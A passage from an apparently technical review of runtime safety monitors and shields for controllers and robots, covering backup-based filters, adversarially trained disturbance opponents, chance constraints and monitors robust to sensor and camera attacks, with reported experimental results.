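The program generated this shield in a fraction of a second, and the circuit needed only 41 logic gates and five one-bit memories. Larger specifications took much longer. For a bus arbiter, which controls access to a connection shared by parts of a chip, the program took 65 seconds for a specification with 15 states and 242 seconds for one with 18. Three others, with 12 to 23 states, exceeded the one-hour limit. The shield has to track sets of possible states, and the number of these sets can double with each additional state in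 the specification.

The bus arbiter example also shows that the number of changed outputs can understate how much a shield disrupts the system. Because of a planted bug, the arbiter tried to start a transfer before the previous one had finished. The shield blocked the start by changing a single output for one step. But the arbiter continued as if the transfer were under way and did not start another until the blocked one would have finished, so the system lost the time of a whole transfer.

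For some specifications, no value of $k$ works. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a surveillance mission. A drone flies between numbered locations, may fly only along the connections between them, and must leave a restricted zone within two steps. An operator sends it into the zone at location 12 and tells it to stay there, so the shield has to override the command and sends it to location 15. The planning software still treats the drone as being at 12, so when the operator asks for location 13, the planner commands a direct flight there. No connection links 15 to 13, so the shield sends the drone to 14 first. If the operator then asks for 12 again, the shield has to change that command too, and the mismatch between the drone's actual location and the one its planner assumes can continue indefinitely after a single violation.

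Humphrey and colleagues' solution is an *admissible* shield, which guarantees recovery within a fixed number of steps where it can. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that would end the deviation soonest if the main controller cooperated. For example, if the operator told the drone to wait at location 13, the drone could catch up from 14. An admissible shield can also recover from new errors during a recovery.

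The design still treats the main controller as an opponent when guaranteeing safety, so the safety properties hold whatever the controller does. It treats the controller as a partner only for permissiveness, on the assumption that an operator has no reason to prolong a deviation from the planned route. If that assumption is wrong, the drone spends longer off its route but remains safe.

### Testing the fallback by simulation

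Physical systems often have too many variables to compute either a perfect filter or a shield of this kind. A monitor can instead simulate a fallback policy while the system runs, as Auto GCAS does, and intervene before the fallback can no longer keep the system safe. How much this restricts the system depends on the fallback and on what the monitor simulates.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such monitors by the set of states in which each leaves the main controller's command unchanged. All three have the same fallback policy and a small set of states in which that policy is known to keep the system safe forever.

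*Model predictive shielding* simulates the main controller for one time step and the fallback after that. If the simulated path avoids catastrophe and ends in the known safe set, the monitor passes the command. Otherwise it switches to the fallback.

*gatekeeper* runs the same test for many possible switching times. It may simulate the main controller for one step, two steps or several seconds before the fallback takes over. It lets the main controller continue if any of these paths is safe.

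*Backup CBF* combines the simulation with a control barrier function. It simulates the fallback from the current state and calculates the margin along that path. It then makes the smallest change to the command that prevents this margin from shrinking too fast.

gatekeeper passes every command that model predictive shielding passes, since one step is among the switching times it tries. Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper leaves the command alone in any state where Backup CBF would do so both there and in all nearby states of its safe set. The result doesn't extend to states at the edge of the region where Backup CBF is inactive. In practice, gatekeeper can try only a limited number of switching times, and if it looks only a short way ahead it behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

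They then simulated two tasks. In the first, a robot must travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. Its fallback is to hide in a pocket at the side. In the second, a car drives along a clear highway lane. Its fallback is to move to an empty lane further over, but another vehicle is driving in the lane between them. The table gives averages over five runs.

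| Task | Monitor | Commands left unchanged | Reached the goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms |
| Highway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | yes | 27.9 ms |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.6 ms |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.6 ms |

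In the hallway, the first two monitors sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot retreated once, then drove on when the monitor found that it could reach safety before the obstacle returned. On the highway, Backup CBF and model predictive shielding changed lanes unnecessarily. The car was safe in its lane, but they triggered the lane change because it was about to become unsafe. Testing several switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computation time in the hallway to 1.3 ms without changing its decisions.

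These figures come from scenarios that clearly show the weakness of the other two methods, and gatekeeper's advantage depends on the fallback being poor. Hsu and colleagues point out that model predictive shielding becomes a perfect filter if it has the best possible fallback and the full winning region. In that case, gatekeeper could gain nothing by looking further ahead.

gatekeeper also relies more heavily on the main controller. It may let the robot leave the pocket when an immediate return would fail, because the simulation shows the robot reaching the goal in time. If the main controller then did something else, the robot could be trapped in the hallway. The monitor therefore has to be able to carry out the verified plan itself, as the monitor of Abate and colleagues does with its stored commands. This is possible when the main controller is a program that the monitor can simulate.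 It would be much harder with a human driver, whose next ten seconds nobody can predict reliably.

Kim and colleagues also assume an exact model with no disturbance when they compare the three methods. A robust version of each method would have to check every path a disturbance could produce, and would intervene more often.

### Switching abruptly or correcting gradually

A perfect filter intervenes only at the last possible moment and may then replace the command completely. This causes particular problems when the main controller is still learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that many different unsafe commands then lead to the same fallback action and outcome. The learning algorithm can't tell which command was closer to being safe, so it learns little about how to avoid the next intervention.

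Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two commands:

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}},$$

where the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. If the main controller asks a car to accelerate at 3 m/s² and the fallback brakes at 8 m/s², a weight of 0.5 gives braking at 2.5 m/s². The main controller still influences the result, so it can learn from it. The blend also makes exploration more cautious near danger, because the variance of the learner's random variations shrinks by a factor of $(1-\lambda)^2$.

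However, a mixture of a safe command and an unsafe one is not always safe. If the main controller steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, their average may go straight into it. AutoSafe chooses $\lambda$ using an approximation of how the safety margin changes between the two commands, and can still switch abruptly if the blend fails a safety check. Cao and colleagues report that AutoSafe was as safe as standard filters in simulation and performed at least as well as other safe learning methods. They also used it to train a physical cart to balance a pole.

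People also react badly to abrupt switching, according to an experiment in *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 83 people drove a racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes in one of three groups. The first group had a last-resort monitor that took over completely when the car reached the boundary of the estimated winning region. The second had a monitor that made gradual corrections, and the third had no monitor. The researchers told everyone that they might receive assistance, to allow for a placebo effect.

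Both monitors used the same neural network, which had learned the value function from more than three weeks of simulated driving. The gradual monitor chose the command closest to the driver's that satisfied

$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the current value, $Q(x,u)$ is the value after applying command $u$, and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the current value were 2 m and $\gamma$ were 0.9, for example, the monitor would refuse any command that reduced it below 1.8 m. It therefore began to intervene well before the boundary.

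| | Last-resort switching | Gradual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| Average size of the change to the driver's input | 0.305 | 0.184 |

The gradual monitor intervened about 50% more often than the last-resort monitor, but drivers who used it felt significantly more in control. They also found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. A designer who compared the monitors only by time without interventions would have chosen the one drivers liked less. Drivers seem to care more about how large and abrupt corrections are than about how often they occur.

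Compared with driving unassisted, gradual correction significantly reduced how often drivers left the track, and it increased satisfaction. Oh and colleagues also conclude that it did not reduce the sense of control or smoothness, but the evidence for this is weaker. The unassisted group had the highest average scores on both. The study found no statistically significant difference, but with only 25 to 29 people in each group, it could have missed a modest one. The simulator also didn't move, so participants could judge smoothness only from what they saw and from the controls.

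The experiment may also exaggerate the drawbacks of switching. The last-resort monitor's fallback was a neural network that had not been trained to drive smoothly, so some of the jerkiness may have come from the fallback rather than the switch. A smoother fallback might have narrowed the gap.

The two monitors did not differ significantly in safety, and neither significantly reduced collisions with the other car. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they had not trained the value function against hostile drivers. They had to assume a weaker opponent to let people race, because a hostile driver could always swerve into a car alongside, and a monitor that guarded against this would have to keep the cars too far apart for anyone to overtake.

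## How strong the opponent should be

Oh and colleagues weakened their opponent so that people could race, and other designers face the same choice when they set the disturbance bound. Weakening the opponent makes the monitor intervene less often, but the guarantee then leaves out disturbances that may occur later.

### The argument for the worst case

A worst-case opponent saves the designer from checking every disturbance separately. Let $J(\pi, d)$ be the smallest margin the system ever has when the monitor follows strategy $\pi$ and the disturbance follows $d$. If the strategy keeps the margin non-negative against the worst disturbance in the bound $D$, then for every $d$ in $D$

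$$J(\pi, d) \ \ge\ \min_{d' \in D} J(\pi, d') \ \ge\ 0.$$

In a simple case like the braking car, a monitor that stops the car in time when the road has lost 2 m/s² of grip also stops it in time when the road has lost less. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses this principle to check one simulated future instead of thousands.

The inequality is always true, but it protects a real system only if the actual disturbance lies within the bound. If the road loses 3 m/s² of grip and the bound is smaller than that, the car may crash even though the proof is correct.

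The designer must also find the true minimum for the strategy that the monitor uses. A robot that leans left is easiest to topple with a push to the left, but the same push might steady a robot that leans right. A monitor that survives another monitor's worst disturbance may therefore still fail under its own. When the disturbance is a single number, such as loss of grip, the worst value is usually obvious, but a push on a walking robot varies in strength, direction, location and timing, so the worst combination is hard to identify.

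### Rare disturbances and probabilistic safety

A common objection is that worst cases are too rare to justify the caution they require. A car that allows for lost grip, for example, has to brake earlier on dry roads too. Setting a separate limit for each disturbance can make the monitor even more cautious, because the opponent can then combine the strongest gust, the slipperiest patch of road and the most worn brakes at the same instant, even if that combination never occurs.

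The probabilistic alternative is a *chance constraint*, which Hsu and colleagues write as

$$P\big(x_k \notin \mathcal{F} \ \text{for all } k \ge 0\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of catastrophic states and $\delta$ is the probability of catastrophe that the designer accepts. The designer supplies a probability distribution for the disturbance, so an extremely unlikely gust has little influence on the design. If $\delta$ is zero and the distribution covers the whole bound, the chance constraint is equivalent to the worst-case requirement. If $\delta$ is positive, the system may fail even when every assumption is correct.

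Some designers apply the constraint to each step separately, which can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is one in a million per step and the system takes ten steps per second. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so if the steps are independent, the probability of a catastrophe within the hour is about 3.5 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the system keeps running.

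The main weakness of the approach is that it requires knowing the distribution. Extreme events seldom appear in the data, so their probabilities are the hardest to estimate. Developers of self-driving cars call this the "long tail". Even if the distribution is correct, a car that always crashes in a condition that occurs on one trip in 10,000 would meet a requirement of 99.9 percent safe trips. Hsu and colleagues trace some of the regulatory investigations into automated driving to systems that are "statistically safe" in this sense.

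Nguyen and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that neither approach is inherently more cautious than the other. They point out that engineers certify a lift for all loads up to 300 kg, not for 95 percent of them. "Worst case" means the worst case in a specified set, so if a robot guards against events that its designers do not care about, the designers should remove those events from the set.

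This is a good answer to the view that worst-case design means preparing for everything conceivable, but it helps less with combinations of disturbances. To exclude the combinations that never occur, the designer has to know which ones those are, which again requires data about how often disturbances occur together.

### The operational design domain

The disturbance bound is part of the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work correctly and safely. Developers of self-driving cars use the term for restrictions such as location, time of day and type of road. For a robot, Nguyen and colleagues include the disturbance bound, the permitted starting states and the catastrophic states. They compare the domain to a social contract between the operator and the public. A fall breaks the contract only if the push that caused it was within the bound, although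 a fall caused by a harder push may hurt someone just as badly.

According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety guarantee only states the conditions under which a system will avoid a particular kind of failure. The domain sets such conditions, and so does a probability distribution for the disturbance. This also answers critics who say that safety guarantees aim for an impossible absolute safety.

Hsu and colleagues use an extreme example to show why the opponent needs a limit. If a designer writes the system's equation as $f(x, u, d) = d$, the disturbance is the next state. This model is consistent with anything that could happen, but it is useless for designing a monitor because the opponent can put the system directly into a catastrophic state.

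Designers can account for moderate errors in the monitor's state estimate by widening the disturbance bound and enlarging the set of catastrophic states. Larger errors, such as those caused by an attack on the sensors, need other methods.

### Training a controller and an opponent together

When a system has too many variables for a grid, nobody can compute the worst opponent exactly. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, train one instead. Their method uses three neural networks: a controller that tries to keep the system safe, a disturbance network that tries to make it fail, and a *critic* that estimates the value function. Training repeats four steps:

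1. The program picks a starting state at random, and an opponent from a leaderboard of earlier disturbance networks. It picks opponents with more wins more often.
2. The controller plays a simulated game against this opponent, and the program records every transition.
3. The program adjusts the critic to fit the Isaacs equation more closely. It adjusts the disturbance network to lower the critic's estimate and the controller to raise it.
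4. From time to time, the current networks play against those on the leaderboard, and the program drops the ones with the worst records.

The program updates the disturbance network more often than the controller. To meet the safety requirement, a single control strategy must work against all disturbances, so the disturbance network must have time to adapt to the controller's current strategy. The leaderboard prevents the controller from learning to beat only its latest opponent.

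Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac tested the method on a simulated race car with five variables, just few enough to solve the problem on a grid of 91 million points. Against the worst-case disturbance computed on the grid, the learned controller failed when started from 10.4 percent of the states in which a perfect controller would have stayed safe.

The learned opponent also missed the failure in 12 percent of the states from which the controller fails in the true worst case. A monitor that relied on this opponent would have treated those states as safe.

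### Certifying a plan at runtime

If the controller network is poor, the monitor intervenes more than necessary, but if the opponent network is poor, the monitor may approve a plan that leads to a crash. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep the learned controller at runtime and replace the learned opponent with every disturbance within the bound.

At each step, the monitor simulates the main controller's command followed by 50 steps of the learned controller, with no disturbance. It then computes a simple feedback rule that steers the car back towards this path after a disturbance. Around each point on the path, it computes a *forward-reachable set*, which contains every state the car could be in at that moment under any allowed disturbance. The monitor approves the command if none of these sets touches an obstacle and the corrections stay within the car's physical limits. Otherwise, it follows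 the last plan that passed these checks.

Once a plan has passed, the car is proven to stay safe for at least 51 steps, or about five seconds, whatever the disturbance does within the bound. Each new plan that passes restarts this period. If no plan passes in that time, the learned controller continues without a guarantee. To extend the guarantee indefinitely, the designer can require each plan to end in a known safe region, as Abate and colleagues do.

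The proof assumes a limit on the error from treating the car's motion as linear near the path. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance bound by 5 percent to allow for this error, so the guarantee also depends on that increase being large enough.

Three monitors were compared from 395 starting states in which the main controller alone would have failed. A monitor that used only the critic's estimate kept the car safe in 94 percent of runs. The rate was 99 percent for one that simulated a game against the learned opponent and 100 percent for the certified monitor.

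Nguyen and colleagues report that the certified monitor also intervened five times as often as the least restrictive monitor, which was computed on the grid. The critic-based monitor reached 100 percent as well, with a similar number of interventions, when it intervened at a slightly higher estimated value. However, that threshold needed tuning by hand and came with no proof.

### The gameplay filter

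The simulated game against a learned opponent did almost as well as the certificate while interfering far less, which makes it attractive for robots with many more variables. Nguyen and colleagues developed it into the *gameplay filter* and tested it on four-legged robots. Their model of the robot has 36 state variables, which describe the position and motion of the body and 12 leg joints.

The filter has a fallback policy and an opponent, which learned by playing against each other in simulation. While the robot walks, the filter repeats these steps about 3.5 times per second:

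1. It receives an estimate of the robot's state and the main controller's proposed behaviour.
2. It simulates the main controller briefly and the fallback policy after that, while the learned opponent pushes the robot throughout.
3. It counts the simulated game as a win if the robot reaches a stable, lowered stance within three seconds without falling first.
4. After a win, the main controller stays in charge until the next result. After a loss, the fallback policy takes over.

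Requiring a stable stance matters because a robot can be upright after three seconds but already toppling. When Nguyen and colleagues shortened the simulated game to ten steps, the filter intervened more often, but the robot still never fell in that test. At short horizons, the robot fell more often with a filter that only required it not to fall during the simulated game than with no filter.

A simulated fall is strong evidence because it identifies a specific series of pushes within the bound that would topple the robot if the filter did not intervene. The filter logs these pushes so engineers can check whether they wanted the robot to guard against them. A simulation in which the robot stays upright is weaker evidence, since it shows only that this opponent failed to topple the robot.

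### Tugs and rough ground

During training, the opponent could push the robot's torso with up to 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object, and the ground was always flat. The robot counted as having fallen if any part other than a foot touched the ground. In the physical tests, a Spirit S40 robot had to walk to a goal while someone pulled it with a rope. The researchers also sent it across rough ground with a 15-degree slope and two foam mounds, the higher one 15 cm tall. The value-based filter in the table used the critic's estimate instead of simulating a game.

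| | Gameplay filter | Value-based filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Tugs of up to about 55 N withstood | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Runs without a fall, tugging | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs without a fall, rough ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to goal, rough ground | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

A run ended when the robot fell, so the robot with the gameplay filter faced more tugs. It fell in three runs, each with a peak force above 50 N, which was outside the design domain. The robot with the value-based filter fell in one run where the force never exceeded 40 N.

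The gameplay filter prevented every fall on the rough ground, even though that terrain was outside the design domain. Successful runs took two and a half times as long with the filter as without one. A person applied the tugs, so they differed between runs, and Nguyen and colleagues caution against reading the results as a precise comparison.

A second robot, the Unitree Go2, stayed upright in eight of ten tugging runs with the gameplay filter, and fell only under forces above 100 N. Without the filter, it fell in all ten runs with the same simple walking controller. But the manufacturer's walking controller kept it upright in seven of ten, so this test gives little evidence that the filter improves on a good commercial controller.

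### The stress test

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to defeat the filter in simulation. They trained a new opponent against each control scheme, solely to exploit its weaknesses, and played every scheme against every opponent. They also tested random pushes, drawn either from anywhere within the bound or only from its extremes. They ran 1,000 games for each pairing, using the same starting states. The table shows the percentage of games without a fall.

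| Disturbance | Gameplay filter | Value-based filter | Fallback policy alone | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, whole bound | 84% | 86% | 88% | 3% |
| Random, extremes only | 89% | 86% | 85% | 3% |
| Opponent trained against the value-based filter | 45% | 44% | 44% | 0% |
| Opponent trained against the fallback policy | 42% | 37% | 37% | 0% |
| Opponent trained against the unfiltered controller | 35% | 34% | 38% | 0% |
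| Opponent trained against the gameplay filter | 3% | 10% | 17% | 0% |

With force limited to 50 N in both cases, the gameplay filter stayed safe in 84 to 89 percent of games against random pushes, but in only 3 percent against the opponent trained to beat it. The random tests therefore revealed almost nothing about the filter's worst case, and they couldn't distinguish the three safety methods either.

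Random pushes miss the worst case because a push is dangerous only when several numbers take dangerous values at once. In this model, a push consists of six numbers, three for the force and three for the point where it acts. If the dangerous values make up a tenth of each number's range, a random push hits the dangerous combination once in a million tries, and two in a row occur once in a trillion. A trained opponent can find the combination and repeat it.

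The same problem affects training. In physical tests, a controller trained only on randomly varied disturbances fell over at pulls of between 43 and 72 N, depending on the direction. The controller trained against an opponent withstood more than 100 N from every direction tested.

However, even an opponent trained against a particular filter may miss the best attack on it. The value-based filter stayed safe in 44 percent of games against the opponent trained against it. The opponent trained against the gameplay filter cut this to 10 percent, although it had never trained against the value-based filter. A stress test therefore gives an upper bound on a monitor's worst-case safety, which a better opponent might lower further.

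Some of the gameplay filter's losses may have been unavoidable. Nobody has computed the winning region for the 36-variable robot, so nobody knows how many of the 1,000 games a perfect monitor would have won.

Nguyen and colleagues have no proof that the training converges, so they expect the learned opponent to play badly in at least some states. The filter could then approve a plan just before a disturbance within the design domain causes a catastrophe. They advise against relying on the filter alone in any system where an eventual catastrophic failure would be unacceptable.

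### When nobody can write down the physics

A designer can limit the opponent's push to 50 N, but many disturbances have no convenient unit. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) studies a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg or flip it upside down, depending on the egg's mass and the oil on the spatula, neither of which the robot can observe.

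The robot uses a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recorded images and commands to predict what will happen next. The network summarises each scene as a long list of numbers, called a latent state. For each command, it predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. Friction affects the spread of this distribution even though none of the numbers stands for friction, because the same command had different results in the recordings.

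In Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, the opponent replaces the predicted distribution $f$ with a less favourable one, $f^d$. Without limits, it could choose latent states that correspond to nothing physically possible. LUCID therefore requires the two distributions to be similar,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f^d \,\|\, f) \le \epsilon,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The next latent state must also resemble those in the training data, according to a score from a separate network.

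The limits come from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for turning past errors into a bound. Seo and Bajcsy run the world model on recordings held back from training and note the largest error in each. They choose a limit that covers a set share of the recordings, such as 99 percent. A new recording from the same source will stay within the limit with at least that probability. This combines the two approaches to safety, since the opponent is worst-case within a limit that holds with a set probability.

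They tested different bounds on a simulated car that drifts unpredictably, for which a grid gives the correct answer.

| Opponent | Safe states classed as unsafe | Unsafe states classed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Half the calibrated limit $\epsilon$ | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated limit $\epsilon$ | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated, but without the resemblance check | 75.9% | 0.0% |

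Doubling the opponent's limit made the monitor reject nearly three quarters of the safe states, while halving it made the monitor accept more than a quarter of the unsafe ones. The car's failure rate was 2.1 percent with a monitor trained against the calibrated opponent, compared with 21.8 percent with one trained without an opponent.

An opponent that is too strong can make a system less safe than a moderate one does. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another while the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. One main controller succeeded in 44 percent of runs, failed in 54 percent and timed out in the rest. LUCID raised successes to 73 percent and lowered failures to 19 percent. Without the resemblance check, the robot never succeeded and still failed in 43 percent of runs. The likely reason is that the opponent could make almost any command look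 disastrous, so the monitor could not identify the safer ones.

As a safety filter, LUCID reduced the failure rate with the physical egg from 44 to 13 percent. In another test, the robot drew eight candidate movements from its main controller and chose the one with the best outcome against the opponent. This raised its success rate from 7 in 20 trials to 14 in 20.

The opponent can only use outcomes that the world model has learned to represent. If no egg stuck to the spatula in the recordings, the robot would not prepare for that. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the statistical guarantee also weakens during the game, because the opponent steers predictions away from the typical cases used to set the limits.

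### Contests between robots

In a contest, the robot faces a real opponent that is trying to win, and a cautious robot may lose. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was approaching faster is at fault for a collision.

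The S2C method first trains a safety filter against an opponent that only tries to make the robot break a safety rule. Then, with the filter switched on, it trains the robot to win against other learning robots. The robot keeps the same filter in competition. The filter searches for the command closest to the robot's own choice that the critic rates as safe, and uses a fallback policy if it finds none.

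Wu and colleagues prove that the filter need not put a robot at a disadvantage. Suppose both robots have perfect filters and have reached an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its strategy. If one of them could do better with another safe strategy and no filter, it could do just as well using that strategy with the filter on, because a perfect filter leaves safe commands unchanged. But then it could gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the equilibrium. The proof covers only opponents that also commit to safe play, so it does not rule out losing to a reckless one.

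S2C was compared with several methods that teach safety and winning together. "Early termination" ends a training game at the first violation, and "adaptive penalty" raises the penalty for violations when they are too frequent. The S2C filter was also added, after training, to robots trained with these methods. In the second game in the table, one robot attacks a line and the other defends it.

| Method | Wins, symmetric game | Safe games | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games |
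|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Adaptive penalty, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer, but it did not make them good players. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the early-termination robot's win rate by 22 percentage points without making it safer. These robots had not learned to play with a filter, so they kept proposing commands that it had to override. The S2C robot had learned tactics that needed fewer corrections.

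Against a human opponent, the S2C robot scored in seven of ten rounds as attacker and stopped the human in seven of ten as defender. It broke a safety rule in two rounds as attacker and one as defender. The early-termination robot succeeded in five rounds as attacker and six as defender, but with only ten rounds per role, these differences are too small to separate the two robots reliably. Another robot, trained with a fixed budget for violations, committed none as defender but never stopped the human, because it walked passively across the field.

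Wu and colleagues also measured how easily an opponent could exploit each robot in the symmetric game. Against S2C, the strongest opponent they tried had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. All of these opponents came from the nine methods in the tournament, and none had trained specifically to beat S2C. The gameplay filter's safe rate fell from at least 35 percent to 3 percent when it faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it, so S2C may be considerably easier to exploit than it appeared in the tournament.

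## When the opponent corrupts what the monitor sees

SMOF assumes that the monitor knows the true state, as do Hsu and colleagues in most of their review and most research on safe control. Widening the disturbance bound can cover moderate errors in the state estimate, but an attacker can do more damage than ordinary noise. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) simulates a safety filter that allows for estimation errors. The filter kept the system safe under random disturbance, but when an attacker corrupted the sensor readings, it failed to intervene and the system became unsafe.

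Noise alone can also make a safety filter perform worse. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) reports preliminary simulations of five filters for a humanoid robot, in which only the information the filters received was corrupted. One filter allowed far more collisions even at low and medium noise, while the one based on a control barrier function stayed fairly stable.

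### Playing with a set of possible states

A monitor that cannot observe the state directly can keep track of every state the system might be in. This set is the monitor's *information state*. After each step, the monitor works out where each possible state could have led, then discards the results that conflict with the new observation:

$$X_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, u_k, d) : x \in X_k,\ d \in D \,\} \cap Y_{k+1}$$

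Here $X_k$ is the information state at step $k$, and $Y_{k+1}$ contains every state compatible with the next observation.

The monitor can then play the safety game on these sets. A set counts as catastrophic if any state in it is catastrophic, because the system may be in that state. An intervention is safe only if it works for every state in the set.

This requirement is stronger than being able to win from each state separately. Suppose a robot drives along a walkway three positions wide, with a drop on either side. In each round the monitor steers it one position left, one position right or straight ahead, and then a gust may push it one position to either side. A monitor that receives the robot's true position can always steer it back to the middle, so a gust can then push it no further than an edge position.

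Suppose the camera shows that the robot is at an edge, but not which one. Steering right saves the robot at the left edge and drives it off at the right edge. Steering left does the reverse, and driving straight lets a gust blow it off either edge. No single command is safe at both edges, so the monitor cannot guarantee safety. The opponent cannot force a fall either, because the monitor might happen to choose the safe command, as in the corridor game with simultaneous moves.

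For a finite system, the attractor algorithm can solve the game on sets. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) proves that a player can guarantee a win from observations alone exactly when it can win the game on sets. This game can be very large, since a system with 20 states has over a million sets. A program can save memory by storing only the largest winning sets, because a monitor that wins from a set also wins from every smaller set inside it. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) presents a method that learns a compact summary of the uncertainty that matters for safety instead of building the full game. It also reports that a small change in what the player can observe may change what the player has to remember.

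Sometimes the designer can handle the uncertainty with a simple rule. A robot in an unmapped building can treat everything it has not yet seen as a possible obstacle. According to Hsu and colleagues, the monitor then needs to allow only commands that leave the robot able to stop within the space it knows to be free. If nothing in the building moves, this works indefinitely, because the known free space only grows. For blind corners, they describe a less cautious method that takes future observations into account by checking whether the robot would detect anyone hidden there in time to avoid them.

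### Altered camera images

Many robots use a neural network to estimate their state from a camera image, and small changes to the image can cause large errors in the estimate. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, present a monitor for such systems. In their main example, an aircraft taxis along a runway while a network estimates its distance from the centreline and its heading. The monitor repeats four steps:

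1. It receives an image that an attacker may have altered. It assumes that the attacker changed each pixel by no more than a known amount, which limits what the original image could have been.
2. A verification program computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's estimate for all of these possible images. It does so with simple linear functions that lie above and below the network's output, so it does not have to try the images one by one.
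3. The monitor widens the bounds by the largest error the network makes on unaltered images. The resulting set $\bar{X}$ contains the true state.
4. It evaluates the main controller's command $u$ in the worst of these states, under the worst disturbance:

$$\Phi(\bar{X}, u) = \min_{x \in \bar{X}}\ \min_{d \in D}\ V\big(f(x,u,d)\big).$$

If the result is not negative, the monitor passes the command. Otherwise it applies the command with the highest $\Phi$.

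As the walkway shows, the best command for the worst possible state could be disastrous in the true one. The safety proof therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that neighbouring states near the boundary of the winning region share a safe direction. For example, steering right helps an aircraft anywhere near the left edge of the runway. The second is that the information state is small enough that, whenever the monitor intervenes, all the possible states in danger lie in one such neighbourhood.

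Suppose both assumptions hold and the danger is at the left edge. The true state is in the winning region, so some rudder angle would keep it there. The monitor steers as far right as it can, which is at least as far right as that angle, and in this neighbourhood steering further right never lowers the value. The aircraft therefore stays in the winning region even though the monitor does not have its exact position.

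A designer can check the first assumption in advance, but the second can be checked only at runtime, because the size of the information state depends on how the network responds to each image. So nobody can be sure before a journey that the guarantee will hold throughout.

The information state can still be large. In one test, a point moves along a line and must stay between $-1$ and $1$. The guarantee holds unless the set of possible positions extends both below $-0.9899$ and above $0.9899$, so the position can be very uncertain as long as the set comes close to only one edge.

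In the taxiing simulation, the attack drove an unprotected aircraft off the runway, but an aircraft with GUARDIAN stayed on it. For about three metres, some positions in the monitor's set of possible positions were already unsafe, and it commanded the sharpest available right turn. Rober and colleagues then sampled 100,000 paths the aircraft could have taken given the images, and all of them were safe. These paths all come from one attacked run, so they support the theorem but give little evidence about other attacks. The monitor's calculation took about 0.03 seconds of each 0.1-second step.

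In a second simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. Under attack, an ordinary safety filter failed to keep the vehicle inside the permitted area, while GUARDIAN kept it inside in all 20 sample runs for each of two landmark layouts. The attack caused larger errors when most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, because the distances gave little information about the vehicle's position across that diagonal. With that layout, GUARDIAN's information states grew and it steered more cautiously.

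Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three control barrier methods that allow for measurement error. In the test on a line, two of these were more cautious than GUARDIAN and the third crossed the boundary. When the measurement error doubled, GUARDIAN could still guarantee safety, but the other three could not.

All of these results come from simulation. The proof covers systems with a single command, or systems like the landmark vehicle that split into parts with one command each. GUARDIAN also computes its value function on a grid, which limits the number of state variables. The guarantee depends on the attacker staying within the assumed limit. A sticker on the lens could change a few pixels by much more than the monitor allows for, and the true state might then lie outside $\bar{X}$.

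### How many sensors an attacker can control

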